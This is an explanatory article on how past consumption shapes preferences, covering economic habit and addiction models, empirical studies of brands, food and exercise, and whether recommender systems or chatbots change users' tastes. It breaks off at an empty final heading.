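# How consumption changes preferences, and whether recommenders change tastes

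## What does it mean for consumption to change a taste?

Consuming some goods changes how much a person wants them later. People who hear a lot of opera often come to want more of it, and smokers crave cigarettes they once did without. Economists call these preferences endogenous, because they come partly from the consumer's own past, and have built formal models of them since at least the 1970s. Recommender systems are programs that choose and order the items a user sees on a music, video or social media service, usually by predicting how the user will respond. If consumption can shape tastes, these programs may shape them too by selecting what people consume.

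Take a listener who has never played much jazz. In March her streaming service recommends a good deal of it, and she goes along. In April she plays twice as much jazz as she did in February. Four things could have happened, alone or together:

- Her taste changed. Taste, or preference, means how much a person wants or enjoys one thing compared with another when both are equally available and equally well known. On this explanation she now enjoys jazz more, relative to other music, than she did in February.
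- Her knowledge changed. She would have liked certain jazz records all along, and now she knows which ones. Records are experience goods: a person learns their quality only by consuming them.
- Her account changed. In March she followed some jazz channels, and their releases now reach her whether or not any program ranks them highly.
- The recommender changed. It now puts jazz at the top of her page, and she plays what is at the top, as she always has.

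Her play count for April looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart one has to look at something else.

### Observations that separate the four explanations

The most useful test is a choice from a neutral menu. A researcher gives the listener a device with no recommender and no account on it, and offers her equal numbers of jazz, folk and rock records in random order. The researcher then compares her picks with those she made from a similar list in February. The table shows the expected result of this test and three others, assuming only one thing has changed.

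| Observation | Taste changed | Knowledge changed | Account changed | Recommender changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz she picks from a neutral menu | More | More | Same | Same |
| Her rating of a jazz record she already knew by heart | Higher | Same | Same | Same |
| Jazz in an unranked list from the channels she follows | Same | Same | More | Same |
| Jazz at the top of her ranked page, with her February follows restored | Same | Same | Same | More |

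The neutral menu separates a change in the listener (taste or knowledge) from a change in her surroundings (account or recommender). It can't separate taste from knowledge, since she may pick more jazz because she recognises the good records. The record she knew by heart helps with this because she had nothing left to learn about it. If she now enjoys it more, new information is a poor explanation. An unranked list from the channels she follows separates the effect of her account from that of the recommender.

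Researchers can easily mistake the effect of the accounts a user follows for a change in the user's tastes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm ended up following at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed. Among those who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off made little difference: 10.0% followed such an account, against 9.8% of those who kept the algorithm. People kept following the accounts they already followed. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence, because it consists of posts from accounts the user may have found through the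 algorithm. If reading habits persist after the ranking is switched off, the cause could be the list of follows rather than a lasting change in taste.

New information can also change what people consume considerably, even if their tastes stay the same. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most strongly and divided them at random into groups. The site could recommend films from one group. The researchers asked users about films from another, which brought those films to mind without endorsing them, and left the rest alone. Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films left alone. Bringing a film to mind added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added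 1.8. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. All of this could happen without any change in users' tastes. The experiment didn't test whether tastes changed too, but it shows that a recommender can more than double consumption of an item while giving people information about it.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) ran the study closest to the jazz case, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Portugal and Spain who did not often listen to electronic music. Every weekday for four weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic music. One group heard many styles and the other heard only trance. Before the sessions, and again four weeks after they ended, the researchers asked how often participants would be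 open to listening to an hour of electronic music, on a scale from once a month to every day. The share who answered in the upper half of the scale rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group.

The answer to the openness question doesn't depend on what a feed offers that day. The researchers also put the full tracks on YouTube rather than Spotify, so that Spotify's recommender would not learn from the experiment. The remaining explanations are taste and knowledge, which the openness question doesn't separate. A person may be open to an hour of electronic music because she likes the sound better or because she has found out that some of it suits her. The study also had no group that heard nothing, so the rise in openness may come partly from answering the same questionnaire six times. The study is weak evidence that a month of recommendations changes a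 taste, but it shows that a better test would need a control group and a way to separate taste from knowledge.

### Taste, belief and revealed preference

A choice is what a person picks from a particular set of options. It depends on her tastes and on her beliefs about what each option will be like. Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, uses music as an example. What people say about their favourite music is a stated preference, and the record of what they play is a revealed one. Economists have tended to trust choices over statements. They have good reason to, because people who say they would pay for healthy food often order a burger instead.

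But the listener's play count is a revealed preference, and it was the same in all four cases. What it reveals is the joint effect of her tastes, her beliefs and the menu. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, give a model in which tastes never move and behaviour changes anyway. The enjoyment that a person gets from a bundle of goods x at time t is

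u_t = α + x_t · β + ε_t

where α is a known baseline, β lists how much she truly likes each good and ε is noise, such as a bad mood. The true tastes β are fixed, but she doesn't know them. She estimates them from everything she has consumed so far, much as a statistician fits a regression line, and she chooses according to the estimate. More experience does not always improve it. A listener whose playlists always mix jazz with bossa nova has trouble telling which of the two she enjoys, and a month of further mixes of the same sort teaches her little. A provider that designs the bundles can in this way speed up her learning or stall it.

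Economists normally treat tastes as fixed, and Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice do not allow for genuine preference change. Stigler and Becker (1977) give the best-known defence of this assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they defend it mainly as a working method. Almost any behaviour can be attributed to a taste for it, so the inquiry stops once an economist explains a difference in behaviour by a difference in taste. An economist who holds tastes fixed has to keep looking for differences in prices, incomes or skills, which can often be checked. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

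Stigler and Becker's first example is music. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had written that "the more good music a man hears, the stronger is his taste for it". Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same and his skill grows. He wants musical appreciation, which he produces from listening time and a trained ear, and past listening trains the ear. (They call this accumulated effect consumption capital, and it is one form of what later models treat as a habit stock, S.) Because he now needs less listening time to produce the same appreciation, he consumes more of it, as he would of anything whose price had fallen.

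That could be a discovery or just a change of vocabulary. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an essay that borrows their title, found their idea of taste startling, because someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed. Training the jazz listener's ear changes her tastes if tastes are about records, but not if they are about appreciation. Neither the neutral menu nor her ratings can settle which description is right, because she would pick the same records and give the old favourite the same higher rating under either one. The definition of taste given earlier concerns things that can be on a menu, and under it a trained ear counts as a change of taste, but learning which records are good does not.

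Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models. In the first, people revise their preferences only because they receive new information. In the second, their prior beliefs may also change. The third is more general and lets their fundamental desires change too. The listener who has found out which records suit her fits the first model. If her taste changed, only the third model fits, unless we follow Stigler and Becker in calling the change skill.

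### How a recommender works

Most large recommenders first gather candidates and then rank them. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the steps in the code that X published in 2025. When a user opens the main page, the system collects about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a final step mixes in advertisements. The user's follows enter when the system gathers posts, before it ranks them, so a change in whom the user follows is different from a change in the recommender, even though the user sees only one page.

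The ranking itself has two parts. For every candidate the system predicts the probability p of several reactions, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a video view, and adds them up with weights w:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, treats the probabilities as forecasts about the user and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 2% predicted chance of a reply went from earning 0.27 points for it to 0.10, though no user had changed. The listener's page could likewise fill with jazz because an engineer changed a weight.

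*DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage. The model predicts whether a profile will engage with a title and for how long. The company retrains it several times a week on fresh viewing data, so its past suggestions help produce the data it learns from next. The paper also reports that a single profile often holds the viewing of both children and adults. An apparent change of taste in such a history may only mean that someone else was watching.

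Engagement is the behaviour that recommenders measure and often try to raise, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Schnabel et al. (2020) distinguish these implicit signals, which a system collects passively, from explicit ones such as ratings, which require some effort from the user. Engagement is a form of revealed preference, but the recommender that records a user's choices also selected the options. According to Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, the dominant account in the literature is that recommenders estimate what users prefer and then supply it. That account overlooks the recommender's role in selecting the options, and Khosrowi and Beck think it cannot justify the systems.

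Many of the algorithms also share the economists' simplifying assumption that tastes are fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that matrix factorisation, a classic method, fills in the blanks in a table of how much each user likes each item, and assumes the table doesn't change with time. If a listener plays more jazz in April, such a system can't represent the possibility that its recommendations changed her taste. It can only treat the new plays as better information about a taste she had all along. Newer systems often track changing tastes, but Lankireddy and colleagues note that the effect of recommendations on those tastes remains unclear.

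### How a chatbot differs

A chatbot writes its answer a word or so at a time instead of ranking items from a catalogue. It uses a model that its developers first trained on a large body of text and then adjusted, in part, with people's ratings. Typically, raters compare alternative answers to the same question, the developers fit a second model that predicts which answer raters will favour, and they train the chatbot to write answers that this second model scores highly. Envisioning's *preference model*, a short reference entry, describes the second model as a training signal and names the gap between what behaviour implies and what people truly want as a key difficulty. Because the ratings come largely from other people, a chatbot can please a new user without having learned anything about her.

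The four explanations still apply if the listener spends March talking about jazz with a chatbot. She may enjoy jazz more, or she may only know more about it, which is more likely here than with a feed because the chatbot tells her things directly. The notes that the service keeps about her between conversations serve the same role as the account, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. The neutral menu still works, since she can pick records on a device without a chatbot. But researchers can't make the comparison that Aridor and colleagues relied on. They could set aside films that MovieLens would have recommended and see how many people watched them anyway, whereas a chatbot leaves no list of the things it might have said.

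## How do economists model tastes that depend on past consumption?

Economists model habit by making a person's current tastes depend on her past consumption. The simplest models measure past consumption by the amount she bought last time. Later ones use a stock that grows as she consumes the good and shrinks when she stops. The models also differ in how far ahead she looks. This matters a great deal for welfare, because two models can predict much the same purchases but imply different answers about whether the habit has made her worse off.

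### Needs that grow with use

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, let past consumption shift present demand. In the linear version of the idea, a person first buys a necessary amount of each good and then divides the money left over among all goods in fixed proportions. The necessary amount m depends on x, the amount she bought last time:

m_t = a + k · x_{t−1}

where a is a fixed minimum and k is the strength of the habit.

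Suppose a woman has $100 a month and spends a fifth of what is left after necessities on concerts. She has never been to one, so she counts none as necessary and spends $20. With a = 0 and k = 0.5, she counts half of that, $10, as necessary the next month and adds a fifth of the remaining $90, for a total of $28. The month after that she spends $31.20, and her spending eventually settles at $33.33. If her budget then rises by $10, her monthly spending on concerts rises by $2 at once and by a total of $3.33 in the long run.

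Each month she makes the best choice she can given her tastes that month, without considering that going to a concert now will leave her needing more concerts later. Economists call such a person myopic.

It is hard to say whether the habit has harmed her. By her new tastes, $20 of concerts is only $10 more than she needs, whereas at the start all of it was extra. But nothing in the model makes her new tastes a better standard than her old ones. One possible solution is to look for a single unchanging utility function that could have produced her demand once her habits settled. (A utility function assigns a number to each bundle of goods, higher for bundles the person prefers.) Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had made a conjecture about when such a long-run function exists. Pollak gave a counterexample in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976), so an economist can't count on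 such a function existing.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker avoid the problem of two standards by keeping tastes fixed and letting skill grow. The cost of musical appreciation to their listener is the value of the time she spends listening, minus the value of the time her added skill will save later. They call this cost a shadow price because no shop charges it. The later saving is worth most to people with many years of listening ahead, so the young have reason to spend more time on music than the immediate pleasure would justify. Older listeners have less reason to keep up the skill, and the shadow price of appreciation may rise again.

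In a harmful addiction, past consumption has the opposite effect. Stigler and Becker's heroin user wants euphoria, and past euphoria makes future euphoria harder to produce. Say a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 after a year. A user who once took 0.8 of a dose to get 8 units might now take 1.4 doses to get 7. He uses more heroin and enjoys less euphoria, though he wants euphoria as much as before. His heroin use grows only if he is reluctant to give up euphoria when its price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore suppose that insensitivity to the price of euphoria leads to growing heroin use, whereas people usually suppose that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

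They also conclude that a user who accurately foresaw the effects is better off than he would be if someone stopped him. They use "harmful" to mean only that use today raises costs later. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, because taking away an option can't help someone whose tastes never change and who knows what will happen.

### A habit stock, worked through

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put the effect of past consumption directly into the utility function. In each period the person gets u(C, S), where C is what she consumes now and S is the habit stock: the accumulated, slowly fading effect of what she consumed before. Lifetime utility is the sum

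u(C₀, S₀) + q·u(C₁, S₁) + q²·u(C₂, S₂) + …

where q, a number below one, is the weight she gives to each period compared with the one before it. Becker and Murphy write the model in continuous time, but it is easier to calculate in steps. The stock then follows the rule

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + C(t)

so a fraction d of the stock fades each period and current consumption adds to it.

It helps to begin with a consumer who does not look ahead at all. Let C be the hours of jazz a listener plays in a week, and let her utility, net of price, be

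C − C²/2 + wCS

The first two terms mean that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The last term means that a larger stock makes every hour more enjoyable, and w measures by how much. She plays jazz until another minute would add no enjoyment, which gives C = 1 + wS. Half the stock fades each week (d = 0.5), and she starts with no stock.

| Week | Hours with w = 0.25 | Hours with w = 0.6 |
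|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 9.15 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 31.70 |
| Long run | Settles at 2 | Grows until time or money runs out |

Both listeners show adjacent complementarity, meaning that consuming more now raises the amount they want in the next periods. Their consumption settles if w is smaller than d, because the stock then fades faster than the habit can rebuild it, and grows otherwise.

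Suppose that someone, perhaps a recommender, pushes one extra hour on the listener with w = 0.25. The next week her stock is one unit higher and she plays an extra 0.25 hours. The week after she plays an extra 0.19, then 0.14, and so on. These later increases add up to one hour. The general formula for this total is w/(d − w), so with w = 0.4 the same push would cause four further hours. In both cases the effect dies away, and she returns to the level at which she would have settled anyway. With w = 0.6, the effect grows by 10% a week instead.

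In the example, the listener's net utility rises from 0.5 in the first week to 2 a week once she has settled at two hours, so nothing suggests that the habit is bad for her. Suppose the stock also does harm, perhaps through lost sleep, and each unit of it lowers her utility by h a week. A myopic listener still plays the same hours, because nothing she does this week can change the stock she already has. But if h = 0.6, her weekly utility once she has settled is −0.4, which is worse than if she had never started. A researcher can't distinguish the two cases from her play count.

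### What changes when she looks ahead

In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer knows that what she consumes today adds to her stock of past consumption tomorrow. She adds the value of a harmful good's future harm to its market price, and subtracts the value of the future benefit if the good is beneficial. Becker and Murphy call the result the full price.

Suppose w is again 0.25 and the listener looks ahead, giving each week 0.9 times the weight of the week before. If the stock does no harm, she starts at 2.9 hours instead of 1 and eventually settles at 11. She plays more in the first week than she enjoys because it will make later weeks better. If h = 0.6, she starts at about 0.05 hours and never goes above 0.2. If h = 0.5, the future harm and future benefit cancel at two hours a week, so she settles there, as the myopic listener does. Harm therefore affects the choices of a listener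 with foresight, although it did not affect the myopic listener's.

Foresight also makes adjacent complementarity harder to satisfy. A larger stock may make the next cigarette more desirable and at the same time make further damage more costly. In Becker and Murphy's model the person smokes more after smoking more only if

(σ + 2δ)·A > B

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, δ is the rate at which the stock fades, A is how strongly the stock raises the value of the next unit, and B is how steeply the harm from additional stock mounts. (In the listener's case B is zero, because each unit of stock costs the same, so any positive w is enough.) Someone who discounts the future heavily meets the condition more easily. Becker and Murphy conclude that people who care mostly about the present are more liable to become addicted to harmful goods.

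A good can meet this condition whether it is harmful or beneficial overall. Jogging, religion and heroin can all be addictive in this sense. Harmful addictions differ from beneficial ones because they involve tolerance, meaning that past use lowers the enjoyment of a given amount while raising the desire for more.

### Unstable habits and quitting at once

A steady state is a level of consumption that replaces the stock that fades. When the habit is strong, the steady state can be unstable, so that a person who starts slightly above or below it moves further away. Suppose the price of an hour rises by 2 for the listener with w = 0.6 and no foresight. At a stock of S, she now plays 0.6S − 1 hours, or none if that is negative. At a stock of 10 she plays five hours, which replaces the five units that fade. At 11 she plays 5.6 hours and loses only 5.5 units, so her habit grows. At 9 she plays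 4.4 hours and loses 4.5 units, so her habit shrinks, and she eventually gives up jazz.

A temporary push can have a permanent effect on someone near such a point. A listener with a stock of 9 was on her way to quitting, but if a bad month takes her to 11, her stock keeps rising after the month is over. Becker and Murphy give the examples of peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, though they note that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after coming home. A push of the same size has no lasting effect on the listener who settles at two hours. The amount of harm or good a temporary influence does therefore depends on both the strength of the habit and how close the person is to a tipping point.

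If complementarity weakens as the stock grows, consumption above the unstable point rises only until it reaches a stable level. People then end up either near zero or at that high level. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people smoke just a little. Drinking is spread more evenly across the population, presumably because alcohol is not addictive for many people.

Still stronger complementarity makes moderate use a poor choice at any time. A cigarette today is worth much more to someone who will be smoking heavily next month than to someone who won't, so the best plan is to smoke heavily throughout or to stop. The best plan jumps from one to the other at a critical stock. A small rise in price or a change in circumstances can take a smoker across that point, and she quits all at once. Becker and Murphy see no weakness of will in this. In their account, she accepts a large short-run loss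 for a larger gain later, and her earlier failed attempts to quit were experiments with ways to reduce that loss.

They explain binges by adding a second stock. In their example of overeating, one stock is a habit of eating, which raises appetite and fades quickly. The other is body weight, which lowers appetite and fades slowly. Eating rises with the habit until weight catches up, then falls and stays low until enough weight has gone, when the cycle starts again. (Satiation, the fall in enjoyment that comes from too much recent exposure, can enter a model in the same way.)

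Some critics objected that the theory portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something, such as a divorce or a death, has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will do it when they find a way whose benefits exceed its drawbacks. The model is consistent with this reading but isn't evidence for it, because Becker and Murphy assume that smokers weigh the future the same way every day, and a smoker who did so would have nothing to regret except bad luck.

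### Present bias

A person with present bias gives extra weight to immediate pleasure in a way that she would overrule in advance or regret later. Economists usually write this by multiplying the whole of the future by a further number b, smaller than one:

u₀ + b·(q·u₁ + q²·u₂ + …)

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure, after subtracting its price, and later does harm that she values at 15 units. With b = 0.5, she counts only 7.5 units of the harm today, so she smokes. When she considers today whether to smoke a cigarette next month, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so b reduces both equally and the harm still outweighs the pleasure. She decides not to smoke next month. When next month comes, the pleasure is immediate again and she smokes.

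Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, added preferences of this kind to Becker and Murphy's model and changed nothing else. The smoker still looks ahead, and still smokes less if she expects cigarettes to cost more later. But she also harms herself by her own standards, since each day she gives her later health less weight than she would have chosen the day before. In the example, a tax worth 7.5 units a cigarette would make her act as if she counted the half of the harm that she now ignores. Economists call this harm to one's later self an internality, by analogy with externalities, the harms that people impose on others. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that this internality makes the best tax on a pack of cigarettes at least a dollar higher than in Becker and Murphy's version.

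Changing one assumption about psychology thus reverses the advice but leaves most of the predictions about prices in place. Gruber and Koszegi support the change with other evidence. In the 2001 published version of their paper, they point out that smokers underestimate how hard quitting will be and look for ways to control themselves. A consistent planner of the kind Becker and Murphy describe might try several methods of quitting, but would not need to restrict her own future choices.

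How much present bias, the tendency to overrate the present, harms a person depends on whether she knows she has it. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) compare people who foresee their future lapses with people who don't. Foresight can help, because someone who knows that one cigarette will lead to many has a strong reason to refuse the first. It can also do harm, because someone who is sure she'll smoke next week anyway gains less by abstaining now. According to the paper, self-control problems in realistic settings are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are partly unaware of them.

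### Preferences that people partly choose

In all these models the person chooses what to consume, and her consumption shapes what she wants later. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) let her choose among worldviews, each of which is a way of judging her experiences. Her current worldview carries over from one period to the next, as the habit stock does in Becker and Murphy's model. When she considers adopting another worldview, she judges the life it would lead to partly by her current one, with a weight λ between zero and one, and partly by the new one, with weight 1 − λ. A lower λ means a more flexible mindset.

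Suppose a woman who plays only classical music gets 5 units of satisfaction from it and would get none from pop. She could become a pop enthusiast, who would get 8 units from pop and 2 from classical. Playing pop would then be worth 0 by her present tastes and 8 by her new ones. If she puts weight λ on her present tastes, she values the change at 8(1 − λ). She changes if this exceeds 5, which requires λ below 0.375. A less flexible person, with a higher λ, keeps her present tastes even though she would report more satisfaction as a pop enthusiast.

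People can also hold a mixture of worldviews. This makes no difference in the example, because any mixture is worse than either extreme. It matters when the new worldview makes every option more enjoyable. Suppose it gives 6 units from classical music, instead of 2, along with the 8 from pop. She can now adopt some of it, keep playing only classical, and enjoy her usual music more. She prefers classical until the new worldview makes up five-sevenths of the mixture. Each step makes the next more acceptable, and she eventually adopts the new view completely and switches to pop, though she would never have agreed to the whole change on the first day. Bernheim and colleagues prove that when one of two worldviews makes every option more enjoyable, a person who foresees her own later choices ends up with it for any λ strictly between zero and one.

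Whether she is worse off depends on which of her standards we use. By her original standard, she gave up 5 units and got nothing, but by her final standard, she gave up 6 and got 8. Stigler and Becker avoided this kind of conflict by holding tastes fixed, but it returns in Bernheim and colleagues' model because tastes can change. The parameter λ describes how she weighed the two standards when she decided, not how an outsider should weigh them.

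### Can a fixed utility function fit anything?

Critics can object that the assumption of fixed tastes explains nothing. An economist can always say that a woman who buys more of something has built up capital for it, or that the capital has faded or done harm if she buys less. Nobody observes this capital directly, so the account seems to fit whatever happens. It may give a theorist nearly as much freedom as the changing tastes that Stigler and Becker objected to.

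Their treatment of advertising strengthens the objection. They argue that an advertisement leaves tastes unchanged and makes households believe, correctly or not, that a product gives them more of what they have always wanted, such as prestige. The quantity of prestige then depends partly on buyers' beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it separately from their purchases.

The theory's history also gives some support to the critics. In 1977 Stigler and Becker argued that users of harmfully addictive goods respond little to higher prices. Becker and Murphy argue that demand for addictive goods tends to be more responsive to price in the long run than demand for other goods. Since both papers assume fixed tastes, their different predictions must come from what each adds about how the stock works.

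But those additions are also the best reply to the objection, because once an economist has specified how the stock builds up and fades, and whether the consumer looks ahead, the model rules out some behaviour. For example, the forward-looking listener settles at two hours a week when w = 0.25, q = 0.9 and h = 0.5. If she learns that the price of an hour will rise permanently by 0.1 next week, she cuts back to about 1.8 hours this week, because she no longer wants to build up so much of a habit. A myopic listener keeps playing two hours until the price changes. Becker and Murphy propose this test to separate their theory from models like Pollak's, and researchers have since run it using taxes that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect.

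For an addictive good, a permanent price rise should reduce consumption more than a temporary one, and its effect should grow with time. A myopic consumer with a habit also responds more in the long run than at first, so a growing response is evidence of habit but little evidence of foresight. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, adds that models with and without habits can predict the same consumption on the day a tax begins but different consumption after it ends. If the price rises by 0.5 for a single week, the myopic listener at two hours plays 1.5 hours that week in either model. The next week she returns to two hours if she has no habit, but plays 1.875 hours if she has one, because her stock is lower.

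Auer also shows that economists can test such models without assuming a particular formula for utility. She derives conditions that a household's prices and purchases must meet if any well-behaved utility function with habits is to explain them, and some purchase records can't meet them. The test can reject a model only because economists decide beforehand which features of a product form habits and how many past periods count. The critics would be right if economists could add another hidden stock after every failure.

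Becker and Murphy also say that their theory differs in more than language from accounts in which two selves compete for control of a person. Suppose a drinker expects a stressful year. In their model, he drinks more now because he expects to drink heavily later, which makes drinking now more worthwhile. In a two-self account, his prudent self might instead use a calm period to join Alcoholics Anonymous and keep the other self in check.

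Price tests are much less helpful for judging whether the person is worse off. A smoker who cuts down before a tax takes effect is not myopic, but she may be either Becker and Murphy's consistent planner or Gruber and Koszegi's present-biased one, since both look ahead and cut down. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether she would pay for something that makes it harder to smoke tomorrow.

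## How well do these models fit ordinary goods?

There is good evidence from groceries, staple foods and exercise that past consumption changes what people want now, and some of the effects last for decades. Economists still disagree about whether Becker and Murphy's model is right to assume that people foresee this.

### Brands that people take with them

A person's past is usually hard to separate from her surroundings. A family in a state where one brand of coffee outsells the rest has probably drunk that brand for years, but it also sees it on every shelf. Moving to another state changes the shelves, prices and advertisements at once, but not the family's past.

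Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used such moves to measure the effect of the past on which brands people buy. They surveyed American households that scan the barcodes of their groceries about where they had lived. They then matched the answers of 38,098 households to two years of purchases in 238 product categories, and compared the two best-selling brands in each category.

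When a person moves to another state, about 60% of the difference between the two states in brand purchases disappears immediately. If the leading brand has 40% of purchases in the state a woman leaves and 70% in the state she moves to, its share of her purchases jumps from 40% to 58%, then reaches only about 64% after 25 years. Even 50 years after a move, migrants still differ measurably from lifelong residents. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that lasting brand preferences account for about 40% of the variation in market shares between states.

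People who move might always have had unusual tastes, so Bronnenberg and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they found that people who moved during the two years of purchase data had, before moving, bought much the same brands as others in their birth state. Second, they looked at 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later. People who had moved before a pair existed bought about the same mix as lifelong residents of their new state. If unusual tastes explained the main result, they should have affected purchases of these newer brands too.

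Bronnenberg and colleagues fitted a habit model to the data and estimated that the stock of past experience fades by 2.6% a year, so half of it is left after about 26 years, compared with one week in the jazz example. People who moved after the age of 25 also drifted towards the brands of their new state, so brand preferences can still change after childhood.

These results may reflect lasting beliefs about quality rather than lasting tastes, in the sense used here. Bronnenberg and colleagues count both as part of brand preference and say that their data can't fully separate them. A mistaken belief could last twenty-five years, long as that seems, because someone who never buys a rival coffee won't find out that she would like it. Past experience matters more in heavily advertised categories and in those where other people see what one consumes. It still matters considerably in the other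 categories, so Bronnenberg and colleagues think that habit is part of the explanation.

### Food tastes in India

A poor household can lose much more by sticking to a familiar grain than a shopper loses by sticking to a familiar brand of coffee. In 1987–88, households in West Bengal spent 48% of their food budget on rice and 5% on wheat. In Rajasthan, where prices were similar, households spent 1% on rice and 30% on wheat. Atkin (2012), in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, calculates that the average household in West Bengal would have got 23% more calories if it had split its spending on the two grains as people in Rajasthan did. More than half of the young children in West Bengal were underweight at about that time.

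Atkin argues that rice was cheap in the Ganges delta because it grows well there, so children ate a lot of it and preferred it as adults. He tested this with five surveys between 1983 and 2005, each covering about 80,000 rural households. For each region, he estimated how much more or less people spent on a food than their incomes and current prices would predict, and treated the difference as the region's taste for it. Tastes were weaker for foods that had been expensive in the past. He estimated that doubling a staple's price a decade earlier would lower its current share of the budget by 3 to 5 percent. After he accounted for past prices, current prices had no clear relation to tastes, as expected if tastes came from earlier consumption.

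The weak point of Atkin's study is its measure of taste. He assumes that households everywhere respond to prices and incomes in the same way, but his own statistical test rejected that assumption. Some of what he calls taste may therefore be a difference in how regions respond to prices.

Migrants are a useful check because they face the same prices as their new neighbours. Atkin (2013), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did. The gap was largest when husband and wife had both moved to a village where their preferred foods were expensive. These households would have consumed 7% more calories with their neighbours' tastes. The gap disappears only after several generations.

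Skill could also explain why migrants keep eating their old foods. Atkin points out that his model is equivalent to one in which tastes never change and families get better at cooking what they usually eat. Stigler and Becker explain a growing enjoyment of music in the same way, with listeners getting better at appreciating it while their tastes stay fixed.

### Paying people to start a habit

Unlike migrants, who choose where to live, people in an experiment can be assigned to treatments at random. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to use a university gym and counted their visits after the payments stopped. Among the 120 students in Chicago, one group received $25 for a single visit, and another received the same $25 plus $100 for eight more visits over the next four weeks. In San Diego, where 156 students completed the experiment, everyone received $175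 for attending three health checks, but some also had to visit the gym once or eight times. Because the payment was the same for every San Diego group, extra money can't explain the differences between them.

| Group | Weekly visits before | Weekly visits after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no required visits | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, one visit and then eight more | 0.60 | 1.24 |
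| San Diego, no required visits | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

In both places, the month of exercise added about two-thirds of a visit a week, measured against the change among students with no required visits. The effect did not clearly fade during the follow-up of seven weeks in Chicago and thirteen in San Diego. A single required visit was enough to show a student where the gym was and how to get in, but it made little difference. That knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, though eight visits may also have taught some students which kinds of exercise they enjoyed.

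All the gain came from students who had been going less than once a week, about half of whom became regular visitors. Students who already went regularly didn't go more often afterwards. A habit model can explain this, since they had been going nearly twice a week and requiring two visits a week added little to their stock.

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) repeated the experiment at Berkeley with 111 people, mostly students, who did not exercise regularly. The month of paid visits raised later attendance by only 0.19 visits a week, less than a third of the earlier effect, though the samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. They also followed people for longer and found that the increase had largely disappeared after the winter break. Other trials of temporary payments for exercise have had mixed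 results.

In *Rational Habit Formation*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) found a more lasting effect on handwashing in India. They gave households soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them. Monitoring households and rewarding them for washing each raised handwashing, and the increases lasted well after the monitoring and rewards ended.

These experiments are good evidence that a temporary push can change later behaviour, but they are less helpful for predicting how long the change will last. A brand preference may last for decades, while a gym habit may nearly disappear over a holiday, so an estimate of how fast the stock fades for one good can't simply be applied to another.

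### Liking what is familiar

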